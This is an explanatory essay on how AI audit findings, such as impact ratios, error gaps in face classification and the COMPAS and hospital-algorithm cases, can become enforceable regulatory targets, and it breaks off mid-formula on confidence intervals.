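# Turning AI audit findings into enforceable regulatory targets

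## What an audit reports and what a regulator can enforce

In an AI audit, people who did not build an AI system check it against stated expectations, so that others can hold someone accountable for the result. Auditors have examined hiring software, housing advertisements, online platforms and the most capable general-purpose models, and some laws now require companies to undergo audits. An audit produces findings, such as a difference in error rates between two groups of people. Turning a finding into an obligation that regulators can enforce takes several decisions, most of which belong to lawmakers rather than auditors.

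An auditor might report that a tool for screening job applications passed 30% of the applicants from one group on to a recruiter and 22% of those from another. The gap may well be bad, but the finding alone does not oblige anyone to act. The two percentages do not establish how large a gap is too large, whether the tool caused this one or simply received applicants with different qualifications, whether the employer or the software company should fix it, or what happens if neither does. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, notes that audits in general give some assurance about how a system performs, but that developers do not necessarily respond by reducing the harm, withdrawing the product or compensating the people affected.

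### What makes an assessment an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified system against articulated expectations, with accountability as its stated or implied aim.

The definition requires independence, meaning operational separation from the engineers who built the system. A team inside the same company can qualify if it is separate enough from those engineers, but their own testing does not count. The audit must also examine a specific system, ideally one in real use, though auditors who cannot get access to a commercial product sometimes test a stand-in. One audit of Proctorio, a product for monitoring students during exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software on which Proctorio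 runs. The definition excludes papers on fairness in the abstract that have no bearing on accountability. It covers audits of safety or malfunction because it is not limited to discrimination.

An audit usually has four stages, although some audits skip one or more. The first is discovering harms, in which the auditor works out which system to examine, whom it might hurt and what evidence would show the harm. For the sifting tool, this might start with complaints from rejected applicants. The second stage is identifying standards, in which the auditor chooses the criterion for judging the system. The third is performance analysis, in which the auditor measures the 30% and the 22%, if the data can be obtained. In the last stage, the auditor communicates the results, which may go to the public, to a regulator or only to the company's legal department.

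The choice of criterion matters most for enforcement. Birhane and colleagues note that a criterion can be as vague as a set of AI principles or as precise as a numerical threshold. If an auditor reports that a tool falls short of a principle of "fairness", the company can reply that it understands fairness differently. A numerical threshold leaves much less room for that reply, but unless a law requires the company to meet the threshold, it may ignore the result.

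A finding's usefulness also depends on when the audit takes place. Auditors can examine a system before release, during a staged release or once it is in wide use. Groves argues for repeated audits, because a tool that seems fair in laboratory tests can still discriminate once an employer uses it on real applicants.

### Contracted and outside auditors

An employer might hire a firm to audit its sifting tool, or a newspaper might test the tool without asking. The firm is a contracted auditor. It works under an agreement with the audited company, which engaged it by choice or because a law required an audit. The company usually selects and pays the auditor, though a government sometimes does both. The newspaper, like academics and campaign groups, is an outside auditor and has no such agreement. Outside auditors choose what to audit and act for the people they believe a system harms. They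 struggle to get the information they need, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods after publication.

Published work uses the terms for auditors inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the audited company and "external" if it has none. By this definition, the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must hire under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act are internal. Groves reserves "internal" for a company's own teams and calls a firm the company hires a "second-party" auditor, as with the civil rights audit that Meta commissioned in 2020. Groves uses "third-party" for regimes in which the law requires an independent audit, even if the company commissions it. The phrase "third-party audit" in a bill or press release therefore doesn't show whether the auditor has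 a contract with the company, which readers would need to check before assuming the two are independent.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

American hiring law has long had a criterion that would fit the sifting tool. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) issued with three other federal bodies, set out how the four agencies would judge tests, interviews and other ways of choosing staff.

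The calculation starts from the selection rate, which is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. Selection need not mean a job offer; it can be any decision to move a candidate forward. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For the sifting tool:

impact ratio = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages members of a race, sex or ethnic group. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and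 0.75 respectively, so only the rate for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

The screening tool would reach a ratio of 0.8 if it advanced 24% of the second group instead of 22%. It would also reach 0.8 if it advanced 27.5% of the first group instead of 30%, which would not help the second group.

A ratio of 0.73 draws scrutiny, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the law. The EEOC describes the rule as "not intended as a legal definition", only a basis for an initial inference and for asking the employer for more information. Agencies may set a low ratio aside when the numbers are so small that chance could explain it. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee safety either. The EEOC imagines an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, and supposes that this rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates are then 90% and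 96%, and the ratio is 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to lose out and the figures come from a large national sample. (Groves's glossary treats any ratio below one as a discriminatory outcome. That is a good deal stricter than the agencies' own usage, and hardly any real hiring process would pass.)

Audits of a single tool are further complicated because the guidelines look first at the whole selection process. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, the tool passes 300 from one and 220 from the other, and recruiters then hire 60 and 50 of those, respectively. The overall selection rates are 6% and 5%, a ratio of 0.83. The agencies would usually take no action over the tool's own ratio of 0.73, because the overall ratio is above the four-fifths threshold.

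Showing clear adverse impact is only the first step in a legal claim. The main statute behind the guidelines is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the government, sets out how a Title VII claim proceeds in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complainant must show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An audit of the sifting tool helps to show causation, more than general workforce statistics would, because it isolates one practice. It doesn't show whether the tool picks people who go on to do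 the job well, or whether a comparable tool with a narrower gap exists. An employer that wins on those points may keep using the tool despite its ratio of 0.73.

Who does the scrutinising has also changed. In May 2023 the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give adverse impact claims low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel noted that the guidelines were still in effect but concluded that they are unconstitutional because they push employers into making decisions by race. It would also let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, which most sifting tools probably do. The opinion advises an agency and does not bind courts. By July the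 EEOC had announced plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that rescission would not change Title VII itself, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims. An employer with a ratio of 0.73 now probably faces more legal risk from them than from the EEOC.

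### What an enforceable target needs

For the 0.73 ratio itself to create a legal obligation, a legislature would have to specify a measure, a threshold, a method of verification, a responsible party and a consequence. The federal guidelines address all five but do not require any particular ratio.

Computing an impact ratio requires deciding who counts as an applicant and which groups to compare. The EEOC counts anyone who has indicated an interest in being considered, but excludes people who withdraw. The guidelines call for comparisons by sex and, separately, by race or ethnicity, for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant workforce. They do not require employers to compare subgroups that combine race and sex, such as Black women and white men. The EEOC thought it unlikely that a neutral procedure would disadvantage such a subgroup while treating each race and each sex evenly,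 but it is mathematically possible.

In the guidelines, the 0.8 threshold prompts further inquiry and is qualified by words like "generally" and by the exceptions already described. A binding limit would need its exceptions written down beforehand, because otherwise every case would become an argument about whether the limit applied.

Verification means that someone other than the employer can check the figure. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records of selection by sex, race and ethnic group and make them available for inspection. If an employer has kept no data and a group is underrepresented in the job, the EEOC and its partner agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

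The guidelines hold the "user" of a selection procedure responsible. Users include employers, unions, employment agencies and licensing boards, but the companies that sell hiring software are not listed. An employer that bought its screening tool may therefore be responsible for a ratio that only the vendor's engineers can change, unless the employer stops using the tool. A new rule has to specify whether the vendor, the employer or both are responsible.

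A target also needs a consequence, because without one companies would be free to miss it. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, which normally means producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. An employer with a low ratio therefore has to justify the procedure. A legislature could set a harsher consequence for the same ratio, such as a fine or an order to stop using the tool.

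Policymakers must separately choose what the obligation applies to. One option is an outcome target, a legally binding level of a measured result that a system must reach, however its operator achieves it. For example, a law could require every hiring tool to keep each group's impact ratio at 0.8 or above. The employer could retrain the tool, replace it or go back to reading applications by hand, as long as the ratio stayed at or above that level.

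A process duty is a legal duty to do something, such as run a test, write a document or appoint an auditor, regardless of the result. The guidelines' call for records is an example, since an employer satisfies it by keeping good records even if they show a terrible ratio. Such duties can still be onerous. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single type of validation study. But a regulator can check compliance fairly easily, because it only has to establish whether the employer did the work.

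A duty to publish is a process duty that relies on other people to react to the results. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and post the results. Groves points out that it does not require them to correct or withdraw a biased tool. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.73 would breach the outcome target just described, but could comply with the New York law by posting that ratio on its website.

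## Why audit studies seldom lead to regulation

Unlike New York's bias audits, most published audits are not required by law. Researchers or reporters choose a system, test it and publish what they find. Birhane and colleagues conclude that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, and that academic audits have had less visible effect than those by journalists, campaign groups and regulators.

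### The survey of academic audits

The academic sample consists of 341 papers from 2018 to 2022. The researchers went through the proceedings of conferences where they expected to find audits, such as the one on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and kept 232 papers that met their definition. They found the other 109 by searching two large libraries of computing and language-technology papers for titles containing any of six terms, including "audit", "bias" and "accountability", and checking the results by hand. They did not search general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, or journals in economics and sociology. The sample therefore covers only audits by computer scientists and their close collaborators.

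Birhane and colleagues sorted the papers into four types. Product audits examine a product in use, such as comment moderation on YouTube, or the model or algorithm behind it. Data audits examine the datasets that developers use to train or test models. Ecosystem audits cover the people and institutions around a system; in one, researchers held workshops with child-welfare workers and families affected by welfare algorithms. The remaining papers comment on auditing or propose new methods. Birhane and colleagues then counted how often certain words appeared in the 337 abstracts they had.

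| Type of study | Abstracts | Mention accountability | Mention bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product audits | 212 | 29 (14%) | 69 (33%) |
| Data audits | 46 | 4 (9%) | 18 (39%) |
| Ecosystem audits | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Commentary and methods | 64 | 18 (28%) | 10 (16%) |

In product audits, "bias" appears more than twice as often as "accountability", which fits the survey's view that these audits mostly diagnose faults and less often call on anyone to fix them. The counts are weak evidence, though. The 33% for ecosystem audits is based on five abstracts. The title search also included "bias" and "accountability" as terms, which probably raises both counts. And a paper that uses neither word can still push a company to act.

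The survey of 341 audit papers found that academic authors usually aim at publication and rarely attach a demand for concrete change to their findings. Many of the prominent papers have co-authors at large technology companies, who usually examine their own companies' systems and datasets. Still, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used set of training pictures, withdrew it after an audit, and a study of loan apps in India may have contributed to Google's tighter limits on the personal data such apps can reach. The survey does not count how many papers led to a change, so "seldom" is the researchers' judgement rather than a measured rate.

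### Audits outside universities

For comparison, the researchers examined two news outlets, six campaign and research groups, three law firms, three consultancies, two government bodies, and audits that Google and Facebook commissioned.

Journalism had the strongest record. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, became a model for later audits, and reporting on Facebook's housing advertisements contributed to a federal settlement. Reporters also showed that an algorithm for allocating donor livers favoured rich, urban patients, and its operators abandoned it. Among campaign groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won an injunction against algorithm-based welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, challenged an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and another that sorted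 visa applications, and the government then dropped both. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Consultancies and commercial law firms had far fewer visible results, partly because they keep their client work confidential.

Birhane and colleagues explain the difference mainly by what auditors do before and after the measurement. Academics put most of their effort into performance analysis, one of the four stages of an audit. Journalists often start from a reader's tip and campaigners from someone who has been harmed, so they know early who cares about the answer, and they plan how to publicise it. The survey found that audits had more effect when the auditor named a system and stated what should change. A regulator can grant or refuse a request to suspend a particular tool, but it can do little with a finding that a class of models shows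 gender bias. Who the auditor was, and whether the audit came before or after release, seemed to matter less.

This is plausible, but the comparison favours the non-academics. It sets 341 papers, most of them obscure, against a few organisations that are prominent partly because their investigations worked. Newspapers must also publish many investigations that change nothing, and a sample of newspaper investigations might look much like the academic sample. Credit is also hard to assign. When the British government abandoned its exam algorithm in 2020, it faced both a threatened court case from Foxglove and student protests. Academic influence tends to be delayed and indirect, as when a reporter borrows a method from a paper, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not easily trace such influence.

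Some audits may also have led to action because they found breaches of existing law. The Idaho injunction, the TikTok fine and the Facebook settlement all enforced existing laws. If so, a better press strategy would help an academic who has found illegal conduct far more than one who hasn't. The survey doesn't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

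One academic audit, Gender Shades, did change products quickly. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that classifies a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that women and darker-skinned people were well represented, and compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

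The researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the company before they tell the public. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the results without company names, and they published the names two months later. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who later co-wrote the survey, repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups.

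| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy also improved, so they did not narrow the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much those two improved over the same period. Still, IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most audits. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit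 named several competitors at once, since none of them wanted to be the last to respond.

The improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and raised the possibility that companies fix only what an audit measures. A US government study tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

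The companies' improvements were also voluntary. No rule fixed an acceptable gap, so Microsoft could reduce its gap to 1.5 points while IBM stopped at 16.7. There was also no agreed way to calculate the error. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, because IBM counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Both figures could be right, and a regulator would have had to choose between them before enforcing anything. Gender Shades did reach lawmakers. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies, and it contributed to campaigns to restrict police use of face recognition. Those campaigns were mostly about whether the police should have the technology at all, not how accurate it must be.

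### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and short games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The audit excluded the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict performance in a particular employer's jobs. HireVue chose which use to audit, and ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) says that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one.

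ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and outsiders, including groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, listed their concerns, and agreed with HireVue what the company would do about each. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue was already testing them against the four-fifths rule, and its policy was not to release an assessment if the gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. That comes close to an outcome target, except that HireVue wrote the policy, ran the tests and could change either. The published report contains no impact ratio for any assessment. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA worked from documents and did not analyse HireVue's data or models. ORCAA also relied on the company's account of which fixes it had made.

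The audit found that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, usually because they contained too little speech, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were the main reason. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, and the difference in referral rates disappeared. The report does not show whether those applicants then got better or worse scores.

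HireVue claimed more in its publicity than the audit supported. In its announcement, HireVue (2021) called the case "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily common or representative of the business. HireVue also said that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in new assessments. The audit is probably the least likely of at least three possible causes of that change, because ORCAA lists the change as under way before its work began. HireVue attributed it to better analysis of language. EPIC's *In re HireVue* also records a privacy group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's facial analysis, and Birhane and colleagues point out that the company announced its changes only after that complaint.

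ORCAA's 2020 audit listed unfinished work at HireVue, which was still studying how accents affect scores and had little data on disability. Some of these issues came up again in March 2025, when the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleged that the software company Intuit had turned down a Deaf Indigenous woman for a seasonal manager's job after an assessment on HireVue's platform. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint cites research in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and HireVue denies the allegations. Whatever the merits of her case, the 2020 audit had set no maximum error rate for such speakers and no deadline for the accent study, so agencies had nothing to follow up.

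ORCAA was open about these limits, and no law required HireVue to commission an audit. The Brookings analysis credits the audit with slightly more transparency than a private review would have brought, but prefers an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company. In that audit, university researchers examined seven models along with source code and data, took payment before delivering results, and kept the right to publish. They still did not disclose the bias statistics of the finished models.

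### What stands between a finding and a regulator

Critics often describe AI auditing as fragmented. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that people do not agree on what an algorithmic audit is. The term "fragmentation" covers at least five problems, each of which hinders regulators in a different way.

Auditors use incompatible methods. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) report in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that there is no consensus on how to carry out an audit, so auditors devise their own procedures. (Several of these researchers work for BABL AI, which sells audits and would gain from a recognised procedure.) In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Srba (2026) examined platforms' audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and found inconsistent methods and large differences in technical depth. A regulator comparing two such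 reports cannot tell whether the platform with fewer reported problems is safer or was tested less strictly.

The lack of shared criteria is a bigger obstacle, because a regulator must show that a company broke a particular rule. One interviewee in HR Brew's *what does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) recalled a conference session on 26 definitions of bias in machine learning. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) finds that audits that check a single stated rule are easier to use in a prosecution than open-ended investigations. Lam and colleagues want criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous verdict from the available evidence.

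A written standard does not guarantee that audits will achieve what its drafters wanted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined a standard for auditing software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA mixtures, along with five audit reports. The standard used vague language and left key concepts undefined, so an audit could comply with it and still miss the drafters' aims. A regulator that adopted such a standard would have to accept any audit that complied, even one that missed those aims.

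Auditors are also scattered across professions. Academics tend to be good at measurement and poor at reaching the public, while campaign groups are often the reverse. Their findings appear in conference papers, news stories and court filings, and cover different versions of a product at different dates. It is rarely anyone's job to repeat an audit after the company updates its software, as Raji and Buolamwini did. An agency that wants to act has to assemble the case itself, and by then the company may have replaced the version the auditors tested.

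Outside auditors often have to test a product without access to its inner workings. In *black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), O'Neil argues that such testing is enough, because an audit only has to establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes the problem should find the cause. That seems right for deciding whether to open an investigation. Such an audit is less helpful when the agency must then prove which practice caused the harm and the company replies that the auditor never saw the real data.

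Finally, there is usually no public body responsible for receiving audit findings and responding to them. Contracted auditors often can't share their findings with a public body anyway. Lam and colleagues report that most audits stay unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements. Outside auditors do publish, but no agency has to read their papers or explain why it did nothing. Birhane and colleagues suggest that authorities collect, review and publish audit results and attach consequences to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an institution, for audits of the most advanced models, that would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and fine them or withdraw their credentials. This would help improve audit quality, but an institution with power only over auditors could not make an AI company change its product.

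### Uniformity and its costs

Standardising audits is the obvious remedy, though there are good arguments against taking it too far. Birhane and colleagues value having a variety of auditors because different groups notice different harms, and they would rather academics learned from journalists than everyone followed one template. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) regards audits by researchers and civil society as vital to enforcing the EU's AI rules. Who writes the template also matters. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects the field to be shaped by traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital, which have little reason to favour a newspaper's methods. The AI Now Institute objects more fundamentally that audits place the burden of holding companies to account on the people with the fewest resources and draw attention away from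 structural reform.

Most of these objections apply to a single method or a single kind of auditor, and are much weaker against a shared criterion and a public body that must respond to findings. If a law set a maximum error gap, a university, a newspaper and a consultancy could each test for it in their own way, and a breach would mean the same thing whoever found it. Open-ended investigations would still be necessary, because a law can't set a threshold for a harm that nobody has noticed, but investigators could send their results to the public body.

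After the survey's sample ended in 2022, New York City's audit requirement took effect in 2023, and the EU's, which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, followed in 2024, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. Both laws rely on contracted auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which Raji also co-wrote, had already criticized policy proposals for concentrating on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. It credits outside audits with moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. Contracted audits may seem less effective partly because the fixes they lead to can go undisclosed.

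Outside audits have continued to produce results. The Dutch student finance agency used an algorithm to choose students for fraud checks. Audits of the algorithm exposed discrimination and led to redress, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents the case as a success alongside Gender Shades. Some academics now design audits around a specific law. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examines how TikTok profiles minors and shows them advertising, with the Digital Services Act as its criterion. Auditors can do this work without the company's cooperation by using automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. The study points out that such tests can also check the official audit reports that platforms commission, so a regulator could use the tests to find out whether a contracted auditor missed something.

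## Choosing a measure and a threshold

To set a minimum impact ratio or a maximum error gap, lawmakers have to decide what to count, for whom, over what period, in comparison with what, and how large a gap to allow. Changing any one of these decisions can change whether the same data breaches the limit.

### From two percentages to a testable rule

Suppose the sifting tool advanced 60 of 200 applicants in one group (30%) and 22 of 100 in the other (22%). The impact ratio of 0.73 is the second group's rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, but the glossary in Groves also allows dividing by the rate for all applicants. The tool advanced 82 of 300 people overall, or 27.3%, which gives a ratio of just over 0.80. The same tool, unchanged, would therefore pass under a rule that used this comparison.

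Deciding whom to count has an even larger effect here. Suppose the employer asks for a licence, which 150 people in the first group and 60 in the second hold, and the tool advances only licence-holders. Among licence-holders, the selection rates are 40% and 37%, and the ratio rises to 0.92. This calculation is right if the job needs the licence, but otherwise it hides the requirement that accounts for most of the exclusions. More data about the tool would not settle whether the job needs the licence.

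If the measure covers only one month of applications, chance can easily produce a large gap, but if it covers several years, the result may mostly describe an older version of the tool. Groves recommends that lawmakers develop metrics for particular risks and regions, and accepts that some risks have no usable metric.

### COMPAS and two ideas of fairness

COMPAS gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as high risk.

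| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both had calculated correctly. ProPublica concluded that it was, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, as the last row of the table shows.

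Northpointe's criterion is called predictive parity. It is a coarser relative of calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. ProPublica's criterion is error rate balance. It requires equal false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) and equal false negative rates (the share of reoffenders rated low risk). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. The quantities obey an equation:

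FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend), PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who reoffend at the base rates in the table. In each group, it rates 60% of reoffenders high risk, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct. Among the Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool catches 306. For 60% of its high-risk ratings to be correct, it must rate 510 people high risk, including 204 who do not reoffend, or 42% of the 490 non-reoffenders. Among the white defendants, 390 reoffend, the tool catches 234, and it wrongly flags 156 of 610 non-reoffenders, or 26%. The tool therefore meets Northpointe's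 criterion but fails ProPublica's by a wide margin.

Someone could instead adjust the tool until, in both groups, it wrongly flagged 33% of non-reoffenders and correctly flagged 60% of reoffenders. A high-risk rating would then mean a 65% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 54% for a white one. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

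Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores that express probabilities. Let x be the average score of people in a group who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across the whole group equals its base rate p, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

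If errors are balanced, x and y are the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to satisfying all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so returning the decision to judges would not remove the conflict.

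In most real settings, it would therefore be impossible to obey a statute that required both calibration and balanced errors. If the statute required only "fairness", each side could choose the measure that favors it. The legislature has to choose between calibration and balanced errors, and there are serious arguments for each.

The case for balanced errors depends on the consequences of a high-risk rating. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with such a rating a longer sentence. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average extra time for Black defendants compared with white defendants is the added sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added two years, the rates in the table would produce an average difference of about five months.

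*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the tool treats each person. A group with many people just above the cutoff will have more false positives, even if the tool scores everyone on the same evidence. A court could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more white defendants, which would help nobody. For sentencing, calibration seems the more basic requirement, since a score that means different things for different groups misleads the judge. But calibration alone is a weak protection, and a legislature that chose it would still have to decide how severely a court may treat someone because of a score.

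Some critics of ProPublica thought its cutoff was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cutoff too. An alternative is equal selection, the idea behind the impact ratio. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may call for it, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

The data have problems too. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake over cutoff dates let too many reoffenders into ProPublica's two-year dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also distorted the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. So whether the mistake changed a legal verdict could depend on which measure the law used. All of these figures also count arrests, not crimes.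 If the police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate goes up, and a tool can predict arrests accurately while overstating that group's risk of offending.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

In one health-care case, the problem was the gap between what a tool predicted and what people cared about. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores and later medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile.

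The algorithm predicted medical spending without using race, and judged by spending it was fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and costs were similarly close among the highest scorers. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure at the same score.

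Both results were true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

To test how much the choice mattered, they trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict something different. The table describes the patients that each new algorithm ranked in the top 3%.

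| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, and a hospital could defend any of them. Predicting cost made sense because the programme existed partly to save money. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the last as with the first.

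The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A regulator that required calibration but let the company choose the outcome would have passed the original algorithm, so the rule has to name the outcome as well as the statistic.

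### Sample size and the burden of proof

Even with an agreed measure, a small audit may not establish much. The sifting tool's ratio of 0.73 compares 22 selections out of 100 with 60 out of 200. Testing the same tool on another 300 people would probably give a different ratio. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

The usual calculation works on the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the error is more symmetrical on that scale. If the tool selects a people out of m in one group and b out of n in the other, the standard error of the log-ratio is approximately

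SE = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

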